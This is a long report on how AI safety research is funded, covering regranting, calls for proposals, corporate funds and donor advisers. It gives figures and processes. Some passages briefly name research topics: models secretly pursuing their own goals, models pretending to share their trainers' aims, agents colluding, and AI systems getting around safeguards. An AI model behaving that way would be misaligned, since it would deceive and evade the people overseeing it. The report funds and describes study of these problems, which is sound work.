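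To set the new standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-backed funders, and divided the list into tiers. They then calculated how much they could spend. A foundation earning a real return of 5% a year will last around 20 years if it spends about 8% of its initial capital annually, and around 50 years if it spends about 5.5%. Open Philanthropy chose a level that would let its spending roughly double before it was on course to run out of capital in about 20 years.

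Under the new standard, it would fund everything in the top four tiers, which accounted for about 40% of the money it had granted in those 18 months. It would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. Including that tier brought the share to 70%. Holden Karnofsky, who announced the change, thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate, so roughly 45% of the money had gone to grants that would no longer qualify. He still expected total spending to stay level or rise in the following years, because so many good projects needed money.

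The Long-Term Future Fund's first increase in its funding bar would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants from 2022. That figure counts grants while Open Philanthropy's counts dollars, so the two cannot be used to tell which funder became stricter. Open Philanthropy's increase cannot all be attributed to FTX's collapse, because Karnofsky did not separate the effect of the collapse from those of the stock market and the growing field.

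### Manifund and public regranting

In 2023 Manifund revived regranting on a much smaller scale. Its founder's previous venture, Manifold Markets, had received a $1 million investment through one of the Future Fund's regrantors. Manifund shows who its regrantors are and what they support, whereas the Future Fund had hidden their names.

In 2022, some readers defended the Future Fund's secrecy about who its regrantors were. They expected named regrantors to receive many requests and to wonder whether new acquaintances only wanted money. Applicants might also study a regrantor's writing and design a proposal to please them. One defender conceded that secrecy also risked favouritism and made regrantors less accountable, but thought those risks smaller. Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to seek funding, because they did not know whom to approach once the open call had closed.

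The first grant to Timaeus followed the platform's usual course:

1. **Posting.** The founders published a proposal in 2023, stating the least money they needed to begin and a higher target.
2. **Offers.** Regrantors read the proposal, could ask questions in public, and decided separately whether to contribute. Four of them offered a total of $143,000.
3. **Checks.** Once offers reach the minimum, Manifund's staff check that the project is charitable and unlikely to cause serious harm, and the recipient signs a grant agreement.
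4. **Payment.** Manifund transfers the money to the recipient's account on the platform, and the recipient withdraws it. If offers fall short of the minimum by the deadline, the money goes back to the people who offered it.

None of the four regrantors had to persuade the others, but each could see what the others had offered and why, which the Future Fund's regrantors generally could not. This openness helps regrantors combine small budgets to start an organisation, but it may also encourage people to follow the first respected funder to make an offer.

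Manifund says it can complete grants in days. It moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January and 1 November 2026, more than the $5.9 million it reports for all of 2025. About two full-time staff run the platform, because regrantors and other donors choose most of the grants. These donors include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which granted $2.77 million through Manifund in those ten months, or 39% of the total. The platform also hosts the Falcon Fund, which one of its regrantors leads.

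Regranting is only part of this activity. Manifund's regrants total $5.1 million, about a sixth of what the Future Fund's regrantors directed in less than four months of 2022. Manifund's experience is therefore useful evidence about grants of $15,000, but much less useful for judging whether delegation could work for a donor with $100 million to spend.

### Two funds backed by companies

AI companies supplied some of the new money in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund that October with more than $10 million. The money came from those four companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The fund supports research on the safety of the most capable models, especially independent tests of what they can do.

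The AI Safety Fund awarded grants through requests for proposals. Its calls in late 2024 covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images or sound made by AI). More than 100 proposals led to 11 grants worth over $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the recipients. Apollo Research is building monitors that use only what AI agents do and say to detect whether they are secretly pursuing their own goals. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Forum announced these grants in December 2025, about a year after the calls, whereas FLI's 2015 competition took a little over five months.

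The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that organises cooperation on public policy, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. This made an industry body directly responsible for funding research on its own members' products, although some of the money came from philanthropists. The Forum says it will use what remains for narrow projects on urgent problems. By the start of November 2026 it had announced no new grantees that year, and Manifund believes the fund is winding down.

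OpenAI promised that its Superalignment Fast Grants would be much quicker. It announced the $10 million programme in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The programme was an extension of the company's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Suitable topics included how to supervise a model on tasks too hard for its supervisors to check, and how to understand a model's internal workings.

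University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could request between $100,000 and $2 million from OpenAI. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment, set a deadline of 18 February 2024 and promised answers within four weeks. By comparison, the Future Fund had granted Andi Peng $42,600 for salary and computing costs in alignment research.

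A company's grant programme depends on its research priorities as well as its money. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team behind the programme, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had joined the team after the Future Fund collapsed, had lost his job at OpenAI the month before. The grants could continue, but researchers had lost the people at OpenAI who were most interested in their results and most likely to argue for another round.

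### The Navigation Fund's pledge

The Navigation Fund is the foundation of Jed McCaleb, a donor in SFF's second round of 2021. It once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, which would have been more than three times the Long-Term Future Fund's yearly giving through 2024 and about half of SFF's total for 2024. According to Manifund, the money seems not to have been given, and the claim is no longer on the foundation's website.

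The foundation may have changed its plans for good reasons, or may have made grants that Manifund did not find. Even so, the case shows why an annual figure on a funder's website is poor evidence of what applicants can expect. The Future Fund's broken promises were easy to notice because specific people were waiting for specific sums. If a foundation never allocates its money, there are no disappointed grantees to report the shortfall, and other donors may stay away from a field because they think it is already funded.

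### Speed, single donors and delegated judgement

The Future Fund's money disappeared because of fraud at FTX, and slower decisions about grantees would not have prevented it. But the fund's speed did increase the number of people exposed. In under four months, it made 262 grants and investments and encouraged recipients to leave jobs and start organisations. A slower fund would have left fewer recipients stranded, but it would also have funded less work.

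The fund mainly vetted grantees and regrantors, although the greatest danger came from the donor. Some people had doubts about Bankman-Fried long before November 2022. In the discussion of the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, a former Alameda employee recalled telling a handful of people, after leaving the company in 2018, that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, and suspected that they had taken this for exaggeration. A member of Lightcone's staff had warned people about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty but accepted his money anyway, partly because this left more of other donors' money for other projects. That reasoning makes sense for one grantee, but if every grantee follows it, a field can come to depend on a dishonest donor whom its members privately distrust.

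Having several donors would have reduced the damage, but only if their fortunes did not fall together. Cryptocurrency and Meta shares both lost much of their value in 2022, so Open Philanthropy had less capital just as the Future Fund's grantees came asking for help. An endowment would also have reduced the damage. FLI depended on a cryptocurrency fortune too, but Buterin gave it an endowment outright in 2021, so it no longer needed his wealth to last. The Future Fund's staff promised grants with money they did not yet hold. With an endowment, the fund would not have needed FTX to keep paying, though it would not have been completely protected, since creditors can sometimes recover gifts from a bankrupt company.

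The collapse is almost no evidence for or against letting regrantors choose grants, because regrantors did not cause it and it ended the experiment before anyone could see how their projects turned out. One reader of the Future Fund's June report had suggested a better test than asking staff for their impressions. A funder could record a score for every application, wait several years, and compare the projects just above the cutoff with those just below it. Both groups would have started out about equally promising, so a clear difference in their later work would show the effect of the funding.

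## Requests for proposals in technical research, 2021 to 2026

Most of the promising applications to the FTX Future Fund's open call came from people who already worked in the field. Requests for proposals (RFPs) in technical research cover a narrower range of problems than that call did, but funders hope to use them to reach people outside their own contacts.

### What a call adds, and what it costs

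Grantmakers who look for projects themselves start with people they know or can find. A call for proposals can reach researchers outside that group because universities pass it on. In March 2025, Narayanan (2025) forwarded Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research to a mailing list at Auburn University in Alabama. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* gave researchers there the award sizes and deadline for a 2026 call on AI agents.

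The best evidence of this reach comes from the Alignment Project, launched in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners include two economists whom a grantmaker looking for alignment researchers could easily have missed, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour.

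Researchers can also learn from a call what the funder wants. Even those who never apply can plan a thesis or a new laboratory around problems that someone is likely to pay for.

Unsuccessful applicants do most of the work of applying. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants spent one day on a short first form, and the 101 on its shortlist spent five more days on a full proposal, they would have worked 1,305 days in total, or about 22 for each of the 60 grants. If all 800 had also written full proposals, the total would have been 4,800 days, or 80 per grant. This is why large calls usually begin with a short expression of interest.

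Reviewing 800 forms at 20 minutes each would take one reader 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. AISI scheduled one week between the deadline and the shortlist, so it needed several readers or very quick judgements.

A fixed list of topics can also leave out good ideas. Open Philanthropy admitted in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that its list for that year favoured areas its evaluators already knew. It would fund some work outside the list but gave priority to proposals that fitted it. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore had a reason to drop it or describe it as something else.

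### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In late 2021, Open Philanthropy requested proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, and in late 2023 for better tests of how well AI agents carry out real-world tasks. Its early 2025 call was much broader, covering 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on them in five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

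Open Philanthropy grouped the areas into five clusters and put a star beside its favourites.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Testing whether safeguards still work when AI systems try to get around them |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Studying when a model pretends to share its trainers' aims |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
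| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the chance of an output too rare to find by sampling |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | New ways to align systems far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for proposals in three areas: language models with more transparent designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. The higher bar for new plans seems at odds with the call's aim of finding techniques that would still work on systems far beyond human level. Open Philanthropy was far from confident that any existing technique would, though the starred work on rare outputs also served this aim. One likely reason for the higher bar is that reviewers find it hard to tell a promising new plan from a hopeless one, whereas they can judge an experiment on today's models by familiar standards.

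An application went through four stages:

1. **Expression of interest.** The applicant wrote 300 words, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. People could submit several ideas, and could apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.
2. **Full proposal.** Staff invited the stronger applicants to send research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation.
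3. **Investigation.** For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their main doubts with the applicant.
4. **Decision and checks.** Staff aimed to decide within about two months, and the applicant then had to pass legal checks before receiving any money.

Open Philanthropy at first promised a decision within two months of the application. The later version, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), counts the two months from the day staff receive the full proposal. Suppose an applicant sent a 300-word application on 1 March, got a reply on 15 March and submitted the full proposal on 5 April. The original wording implied a decision by about 1 May and the revised wording implies one by about 5 June, a five-week difference that can matter to someone with a job offer or a lease to sign.

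Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. The money could pay for several kinds of work:

- Research expenses, such as cloud computing, access to companies' AI models and data produced by people. Staff expected to decide some of these requests faster.
- A single project, including salaries, usually lasting six months to two years.
- The start-up costs of a new academic laboratory, even for someone still looking for a faculty post.
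- General support for an existing research nonprofit.
- A new research organisation, or a new team inside an existing one, which had to meet a higher standard and pass more checks.

This range made the call useful both to a doctoral student who needed computing credits and to a group that wanted to open an institute. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported such students but not such groups, and Open Philanthropy's own investigations had mostly led to grants for groups.

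Applications closed on 15 April 2025. The form stayed open until 15 July for people staff had asked to revise and resubmit their ideas. Other late applicants could also use it, but they had to meet a high standard and wait longer for replies, because most of the staff had moved on to later stages of the project.

Open Philanthropy described the RFP as partly an experiment to measure demand for safety funding, but Coefficient Giving's page for the now-closed call doesn't give the number of applications or the amount awarded. Without the number of applications, outsiders can't work out the success rate or tell whether the field lacked money or good proposals. If staff spent exactly the planned $40 million, the call would account for about a quarter of the $157 million total that Coefficient's technical safety team granted in 2025.

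The team still seems open to issuing requests for proposals (RFPs). MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with the team, lists shaping future RFPs among the fellows' possible tasks, along with investigating grants and helping to found new organisations.

### The call that Coefficient closed

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI staff said they had closed a request for proposals (RFP) to free staff for active grantmaking. They very probably meant the AI governance RFP, which closed on 25 January 2026, because Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on governance gives the same reason. The technical RFP had ended nine months earlier, on its planned date.

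The governance call covered six subjects, from liability law to technical ways of checking that AI developers keep their promises. Applicants could expect to spend up to an hour on the first form and two to six hours on a full proposal. Coefficient aimed to respond within three weeks at each stage, and most applicants would hear sooner. It planned to give no feedback on most first forms.

Coefficient closed the form even though it had hoped to keep it open indefinitely and was pleased with the projects it had funded. Its staff had dozens of new organisations in mind, but waiting for the right founder to apply could take years, and they expected AI to advance quickly in the meantime. They reported strong success from recruiting founders themselves, but gave no figures for comparing this approach with the call.

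Closing the call had drawbacks. Active grantmaking is slower, so the same team may distribute less money. Staff can also search only for gaps they have noticed, and applicants may know about problems that staff have missed. The call could also bring strong applications to the attention of more than 20 other philanthropists who were willing to hear about them. Small projects lost less, because Coefficient already preferred other funders to handle requests below $200,000 a year.

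The trade-off makes sense if a few missing organisations matter more than a larger number of ordinary projects. This is plausible, but neither side can show it from published results. Coefficient has since partly combined the methods in Project Tailwind, its open call for founders.

A funder may also change its plans after people have applied. On 7 February 2026, Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for a call on forecasting and reasoning with AI. Less than three weeks later, according to its *Request for Proposals* on that subject, it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It continued to assess the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than it had announced, so a good proposal could be rejected because the funder's priorities had changed.

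### Schmidt Sciences and academic research

Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, relies on calls for proposals much more than Coefficient does and generally does not accept unsolicited ones. It focuses on university researchers, who it believes have useful expertise but lack the money and computing power to apply it to AI safety.

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects to share about $10 million from its new AI Safety Science programme. The projects were meant to develop sound technical methods for testing language models, so that the models would be less likely to cause harm, make mistakes or be misused. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered computing power, and OpenAI offered access to its models (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The foundation also planned to bring the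 winners together in California to share their work.

The winners that the programme named were already well known. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI. Narayanan's selection suggests that the programme reached beyond the people who worry most about losing control of AI. The list doesn't show whether the programme also found little-known researchers.

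Schmidt Sciences later added 21 projects on the safety of models that use more computing power to think through an answer. It did not publish a date or a total for these awards, but Manifund used university announcements from March 2026 to date them to early that year.

The foundation then ran three calls in 2026, one of them with partners.

| Call | Deadline | Grant sizes | Decisions due |
|---|---|---|---|
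| Science of Trustworthy AI | 17 May | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million | Summer 2026 |
| Interpretability | 26 May | Not known | Summer 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety | 8 August | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Autumn 2026 |

Griffin (2026) reports in *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* that the largest grants were for long projects by teams from several disciplines. Smaller projects could last one to three years, according to the grant-search service Granted AI. A single $5 million award would equal half of what Schmidt Sciences gave to all 27 projects in 2025, so the foundation was willing to support much larger groups than before.

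By 1 November 2026 the foundation had announced no winners from any of the three calls. Decisions on two of them had been due in summer, so those were late, at least publicly, while decisions on the multi-agent call were not due for some weeks. Applicants may know more than the public, because the foundation never properly announced its 21 awards from earlier in the year either. Michael Belinsky, who led the safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, between the spring deadlines and the promised decisions. His departure may have slowed the work, and Manifund found no successor named on the foundation's website.

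On 1 November the foundation had no AI safety call open, and its interpretability page no longer mentioned a future funding round. A researcher who missed the deadlines can't write to the foundation with an idea instead. This is a weakness of relying on calls, because newcomers have almost no way to seek funding between calls.

### A shared call on interacting AI agents

The multi-agent call was for research on how many AI agents, built and run by different organisations, interact. Agents that behave well alone might collude or set off a sudden burst of trading when they encounter one another. The five partners were Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charity Google.org, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems.

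The funders together offered up to $10 million, enough for ten grants of the largest size or 33 grants of $300,000. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic test environments, how groups of agents behave, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control agents at scale.

Researchers had about eight weeks to apply after the announcement on 11 June. Google DeepMind gave the deadline as 8 August, while Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gave it as 9 August.

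A shared call saves applicants from writing five proposals and funders from reviewing the same work five times. Schmidt Sciences ran the process, and the partners considered the applications together. Their criteria included scientific quality and whether commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem. The second criterion was especially important because Google sells AI agents and has its own reasons to make them work safely together. Without it, charitable money could pay for research that companies would have done anyway.

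Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, nonprofits and universities anywhere could lead a project, and companies could join as partners. Independent researchers could apply but had to find an eligible organisation to hold the money before an award became final. The funding partners excluded work that promoted particular policies or laws. They allowed applicants to use AI to draft proposals but would not read letters of support.

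The terms depended partly on which partner paid. Schmidt Sciences capped university overheads at 10% of the award. It also funded multi-year projects one year at a time and guaranteed only the first year. This lets the foundation stop supporting a project that goes badly, but it makes hiring harder, because a laboratory with one year of guaranteed money may be unable to offer a postdoctoral researcher a two-year contract. Schmidt Sciences would pay more in advance if the university proved that its rules or local law required it.

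Groups outside the United States could wait up to 90 days longer while an outside service confirmed that their institution counted as a charity under US law. Schmidt Sciences paid the service's fee. A laboratory that learned in late November that it had won a grant might not receive its first payment until late February.

### Who chooses in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project has many more backers than the multi-agent call, including governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI opened it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and others joined later, raising the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. AISI also offered computing power and advice from its researchers.

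The first form was much longer than Open Philanthropy's. Applicants could write up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget, and list up to five relevant pieces of earlier work, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Companies, universities and nonprofits could all apply. AISI judged each idea on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team was likely to deliver it.

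Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from a Research Sponsor, an adviser AISI assigned to them. This is far more help than most open calls provide, and it could particularly benefit economists or mathematicians who were new to alignment. It also creates a conflict of interest, since an adviser who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

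According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, a panel independent of the assigned sponsors assesses the full proposals. Each funder may also score them by its own criteria, and the final decisions take account of these reviews. AISI reported that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the 2025 proposals in depth.

No single institution's preferences therefore determine all the awards, and a proposal that one backer strongly favors may have a better chance. But the rules also allow AI companies to score proposals for research on how to control their own products. AISI's announcement of the results doesn't list which backers scored proposals, so outsiders can't tell how much influence any company had.

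An advisory board guides the project's strategy. Its members include Bengio, Kolter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, according to Schmidt Sciences. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is among the 60 winners. It is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. An adviser with an organisation in the competition may help to shape the priorities by which the panel judges it, although advising on strategy is a different job from choosing grantees, and Bengio's standing in the field could easily explain LawZero's success.

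About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist of 101, and 60 of those won funding, so the first form was much harder to pass than the final stage. At most 7.5% of all applicants succeeded, compared with 4% in the Future Fund's open call and about 12% in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. The average award was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects, and the later donors probably made a large difference to who won.

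AISI had planned to decide by 19 November 2025, but the UK government did not announce the winners until February 2026. Some applicants may have heard privately before then. GovConExec reports that the 60 funded projects spanned eight countries, while applicants came from 42. These figures are not enough to tell whether the panel favoured certain countries or received stronger proposals from them.

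Winners normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A university can pay salaries while it waits, but a small nonprofit with no savings may struggle to do so. AISI will consider paying some of the money in advance in exceptional cases.

UK AISI announced that a second round would open in summer 2026, but by August it was telling researchers in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants.

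## Donor advisers and funds that choose their own grantees, 2023 to 2026

Much of the money for AI safety is awarded without a call for proposals. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Astralis Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) find most of their grantees themselves. Manifund expects these four to give about $440 million in 2026, nearly a quarter of the total giving it forecasts. Halcyon Futures, which backs founders, also finds most of its grantees itself, but it publishes no annual figure for its giving.

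### How advised giving works

A donor adviser begins with what a client wants to achieve, such as reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how its staff then choose areas using much the same three tests as Open Philanthropy, and draw up a longlist of projects from their own research and a network of outside experts.

Longview investigates the most promising projects in two stages. Staff first ask what the grant's largest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the key people are, and how it might fail or do harm. They then answer the remaining questions, settle the budget and make specific predictions. Longview recommends the grant only if at least two staff members consider it exceptional.

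The client receives a written report with the reasons for the grant, the best case against it, numerical predictions and a plan for monitoring progress. If the client approves, Longview checks the recipient's governance and registration and helps to arrange payment. Staff later ask whether the grant met their expectations and whether they would make it again. They investigate again before any renewal.

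A project therefore has to reach the longlist, usually because someone in the network mentions it or a member of staff notices its work. If nobody does, the founders get neither a rejection nor any feedback. The client can also refuse after a favourable investigation, so an inquiry from Longview doesn't guarantee a grant. But a project that does well may gain several donors through one adviser.

Founders can improve their chances by publishing their work, asking existing funders for introductions, or posting a proposal on Manifund, where AISTOF makes some of its grants. BlueDot offers to introduce recipients of its Seed Grants ($20,000 to $200,000) to Longview and Coefficient.

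### Longview Philanthropy

The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. Its chief executive is Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst. Longview directed over $75 million across all its causes in 2025, and Manifund attributes over $60 million of that to AI. The $200 million listed for Longview in Manifund's table for 2026 was a target.

Longview also runs private funds for donors who give over $100,000 and let its staff choose the grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes the largest part of its AI work, outside individual advice, that has public figures. The fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025. It can fund work ranging from research and engineering to communications and advocacy, and can pay to start new organisations. Longview offers the fund's first report only to people considering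 a gift of over $100,000. It says in an appeal to donors that private reports let it support confidential projects and ones with a wider range of possible outcomes.

Comments on that appeal show that people who trust Longview's staff can still disagree about a fund's strategy, however carefully Longview investigates grants. One commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on the possible wellbeing of AI systems. The commenter feared the latter would draw people towards the welfare of today's models and away from decisions about digital minds in the far future. The fund's manager shared the long-term goal but thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it.

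Longview sometimes issues requests for proposals, though it had none open at the start of November 2026. Otherwise its staff find projects themselves.

The Emerging Challenges Fund was Longview's fund for smaller donors and covered AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview launched it with Giving What We Can in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. Its early grants included $220,000 for an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023). According to the fund's 2024 report, it gave $733,000 that year in emergency support to six European civil society organisations working on the EU AI Act, and $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government.

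In 2025, 2,171 donors gave Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund $1.5 million, an average of about $690 each. Longview reports that the fund has granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, which is about 5% of what Longview directed in 2025 alone. Longview is closing the fund after a last round in late 2026, because a public fund needs sustained attention and Longview believes it is better at advising major donors. Closing it is a sensible use of Longview's staff, but it leaves small donors without a Longview fund for AI.

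### Macroscopic

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that gives away its own money. Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had around $200 million in assets, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It later took its present name.

Its AI interests are unusual among the large funders:

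- Misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, which it tries to prevent through controls on computing power and better information security.
- Cooperation between advanced AI systems, so that systems acting for different people or countries don't end up in destructive conflict.
- AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection.

Macroscopic's early commitments included $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to help Carnegie Mellon University start a cooperative AI laboratory under Vincent Conitzer, both in 2021. The foundation still names the $15 million as its backing. It helped run the 2026 call on interacting AI agents, so researchers with no link to Macroscopic may benefit from Macroscopic's money through an open competition. The EA Forum page *Macroscopic Ventures* also lists grants to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Institute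 for Law & AI and a New York University programme on minds, ethics and policy.

Macroscopic's figure of $100 million for 2026 is an upper limit that also covers other causes, including animal welfare. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes it as grants and investments together. Manifund's table counts the full amount as AI safety giving, which probably overstates Macroscopic's support for the field.

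Macroscopic's assets have presumably grown since 2022, because a nonprofit with $200 million could not spend $100 million a year for long. It invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, and those shares, if it kept them, are a likely reason for the growth.

Grants range from $100,000 to $15 million. Anyone can email a proposal, but Macroscopic does not answer most of them.

### Astralis

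Astralis consists of a UK nonprofit and a Swedish sister foundation. Its president, Vilhelm Skoglund, also runs a family office (a firm that manages a wealthy family's money), according to Foresight Institute's *Vilhelm Skoglund*. No single donor dominates Astralis's pooled fund, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

Astralis's geographic focus sets it apart from most of the field's funders, which are largely American or British. It supports AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and safety and governance work in Europe. It is also considering grants for the oversight of AI companies. Its named grantees include the Institute for Law & AI's EU team, the Simon Institute and the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

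Astralis granted a little over $30 million to more than 15 organisations in its first 18 months, an average of around $2 million each. It publishes no totals on its own site. According to an August 2026 job posting that Manifund found on another organisation's job board, Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of it. The posting didn't define "mobilized", which could mean raised, promised or paid out. It also gave a separate goal of $100 million in grants for 2027.

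Astralis does not accept unsolicited grant requests, although people can email it with ideas. Groups in countries where it has no contacts may find it especially hard to get funding through Astralis, since local knowledge is part of what it offers its donors.

### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, started AISTOF in September 2023 to fill urgent gaps in governance, technical alignment and the evaluation of AI systems. According to an unfinished profile by Manifold Markets (2025), AISTOF's donors each give $100,000 to $10 million a year.

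Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants. That is nearly one grant a week, with about one full-time member of staff. Of these grants, 46 went through Manifund, totalling $4.6 million, or $100,000 each on average. Some were much smaller. One, which Manifund lists under Zhang's name, gave an American doctoral student $13,000 to take a temporary job at the UK government's science and technology department. A grant of that size can determine whether someone takes a job, but only if it arrives before the job starts.

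Outsiders have to estimate AISTOF's yearly giving. Manifund projects $40 million for 2026 in its table, but the estimate in its *Trace* database is $25 million. The *Trace* estimate of the fund's lifetime giving is $47 million, well above the $30 million that AISTOF says it has raised. The fund's description may be out of date, or the estimate may be too high.

AISTOF has no application form, so either Zhang contacts a project or its founders contact him. He also sits on the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* lists him as one of the people who can approve the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants. These roles help him spot gaps that several funders have missed, and they make his opinion unusually important to a project looking for its first supporter.

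### Halcyon Futures

Mike McCormick, a former partner at a venture capital firm with more than $1 billion under management, founded Halcyon in 2023. Halcyon is both a nonprofit and an investment firm, so it can support founders before they decide whether to start a charity or a company. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* says that Halcyon works on AI security and global resilience, and that its interests include recruiting and public communications.

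Halcyon seeks out accomplished leaders, advises them on moving into the field and helps them create organisations. It offers up to $500,000 for a career change and up to $3 million to start a nonprofit. It also invests up to $5 million in companies, and sometimes much more. It accepts approaches only by email. Halcyon also contributed to the Alignment Project, according to AISI.

By its own count, Halcyon has supported 200 career changes and helped to launch 30 organisations, which have raised $500 million from others. In Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick reports more than 20 organisations and $300 million for the first two years. These totals are poor evidence of Halcyon's effect on safety. One or two companies could account for most of the money, and experienced founders might have raised much of it without help. Investors also back companies for expected profits, whether or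 not the products make AI safer.

### How can a donor tell whether an adviser is good?

Donors usually hire an adviser because they can't judge projects themselves, which also makes it hard for them to judge the adviser. Giving What We Can tries to help by reviewing advisers. It surveyed 16 fundraising organisations about which advisers they might rely on after a favourable review, and six named Longview.

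In 2023 Giving What We Can assessed the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) explains that donations to the public fund often paid for projects that one of Longview's clients, or another funder, would have supported anyway. A $1,000 donation might therefore free $1,000 of a client's money for the next project Longview would recommend, so the evaluators had to examine Longview's grantmaking as a whole.

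Longview gave them some private information on all the public fund's grants, including almost all the reasoning behind several. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other grants or investigations, as well as questionnaires, process documents and an annotated list of advisers. They found that the process was sound and generally worked as Longview described. They were surprised by how large Longview's network was and how actively staff used it to find and shape projects.

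But the evidence had important gaps. The evaluators saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then turned down, so they learned little about how it rejects proposals. They found many signs that it coordinated with other funders but did not check detailed examples. They had about ten working days for each organisation, including planning and internal discussion, and lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks. They also had a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started the fund, asked Longview to manage it and written its public reports. It stopped writing the reports partway through the evaluation.

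Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* found that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic selection process and plenty of room for more money. It also found that the fund's managers needed to record their reasons better and answer applicants faster, and it attributed both problems mainly to a shortage of grantmaking capacity. Giving What We Can saw no clear reason to prefer either fund, so it recommended both and split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

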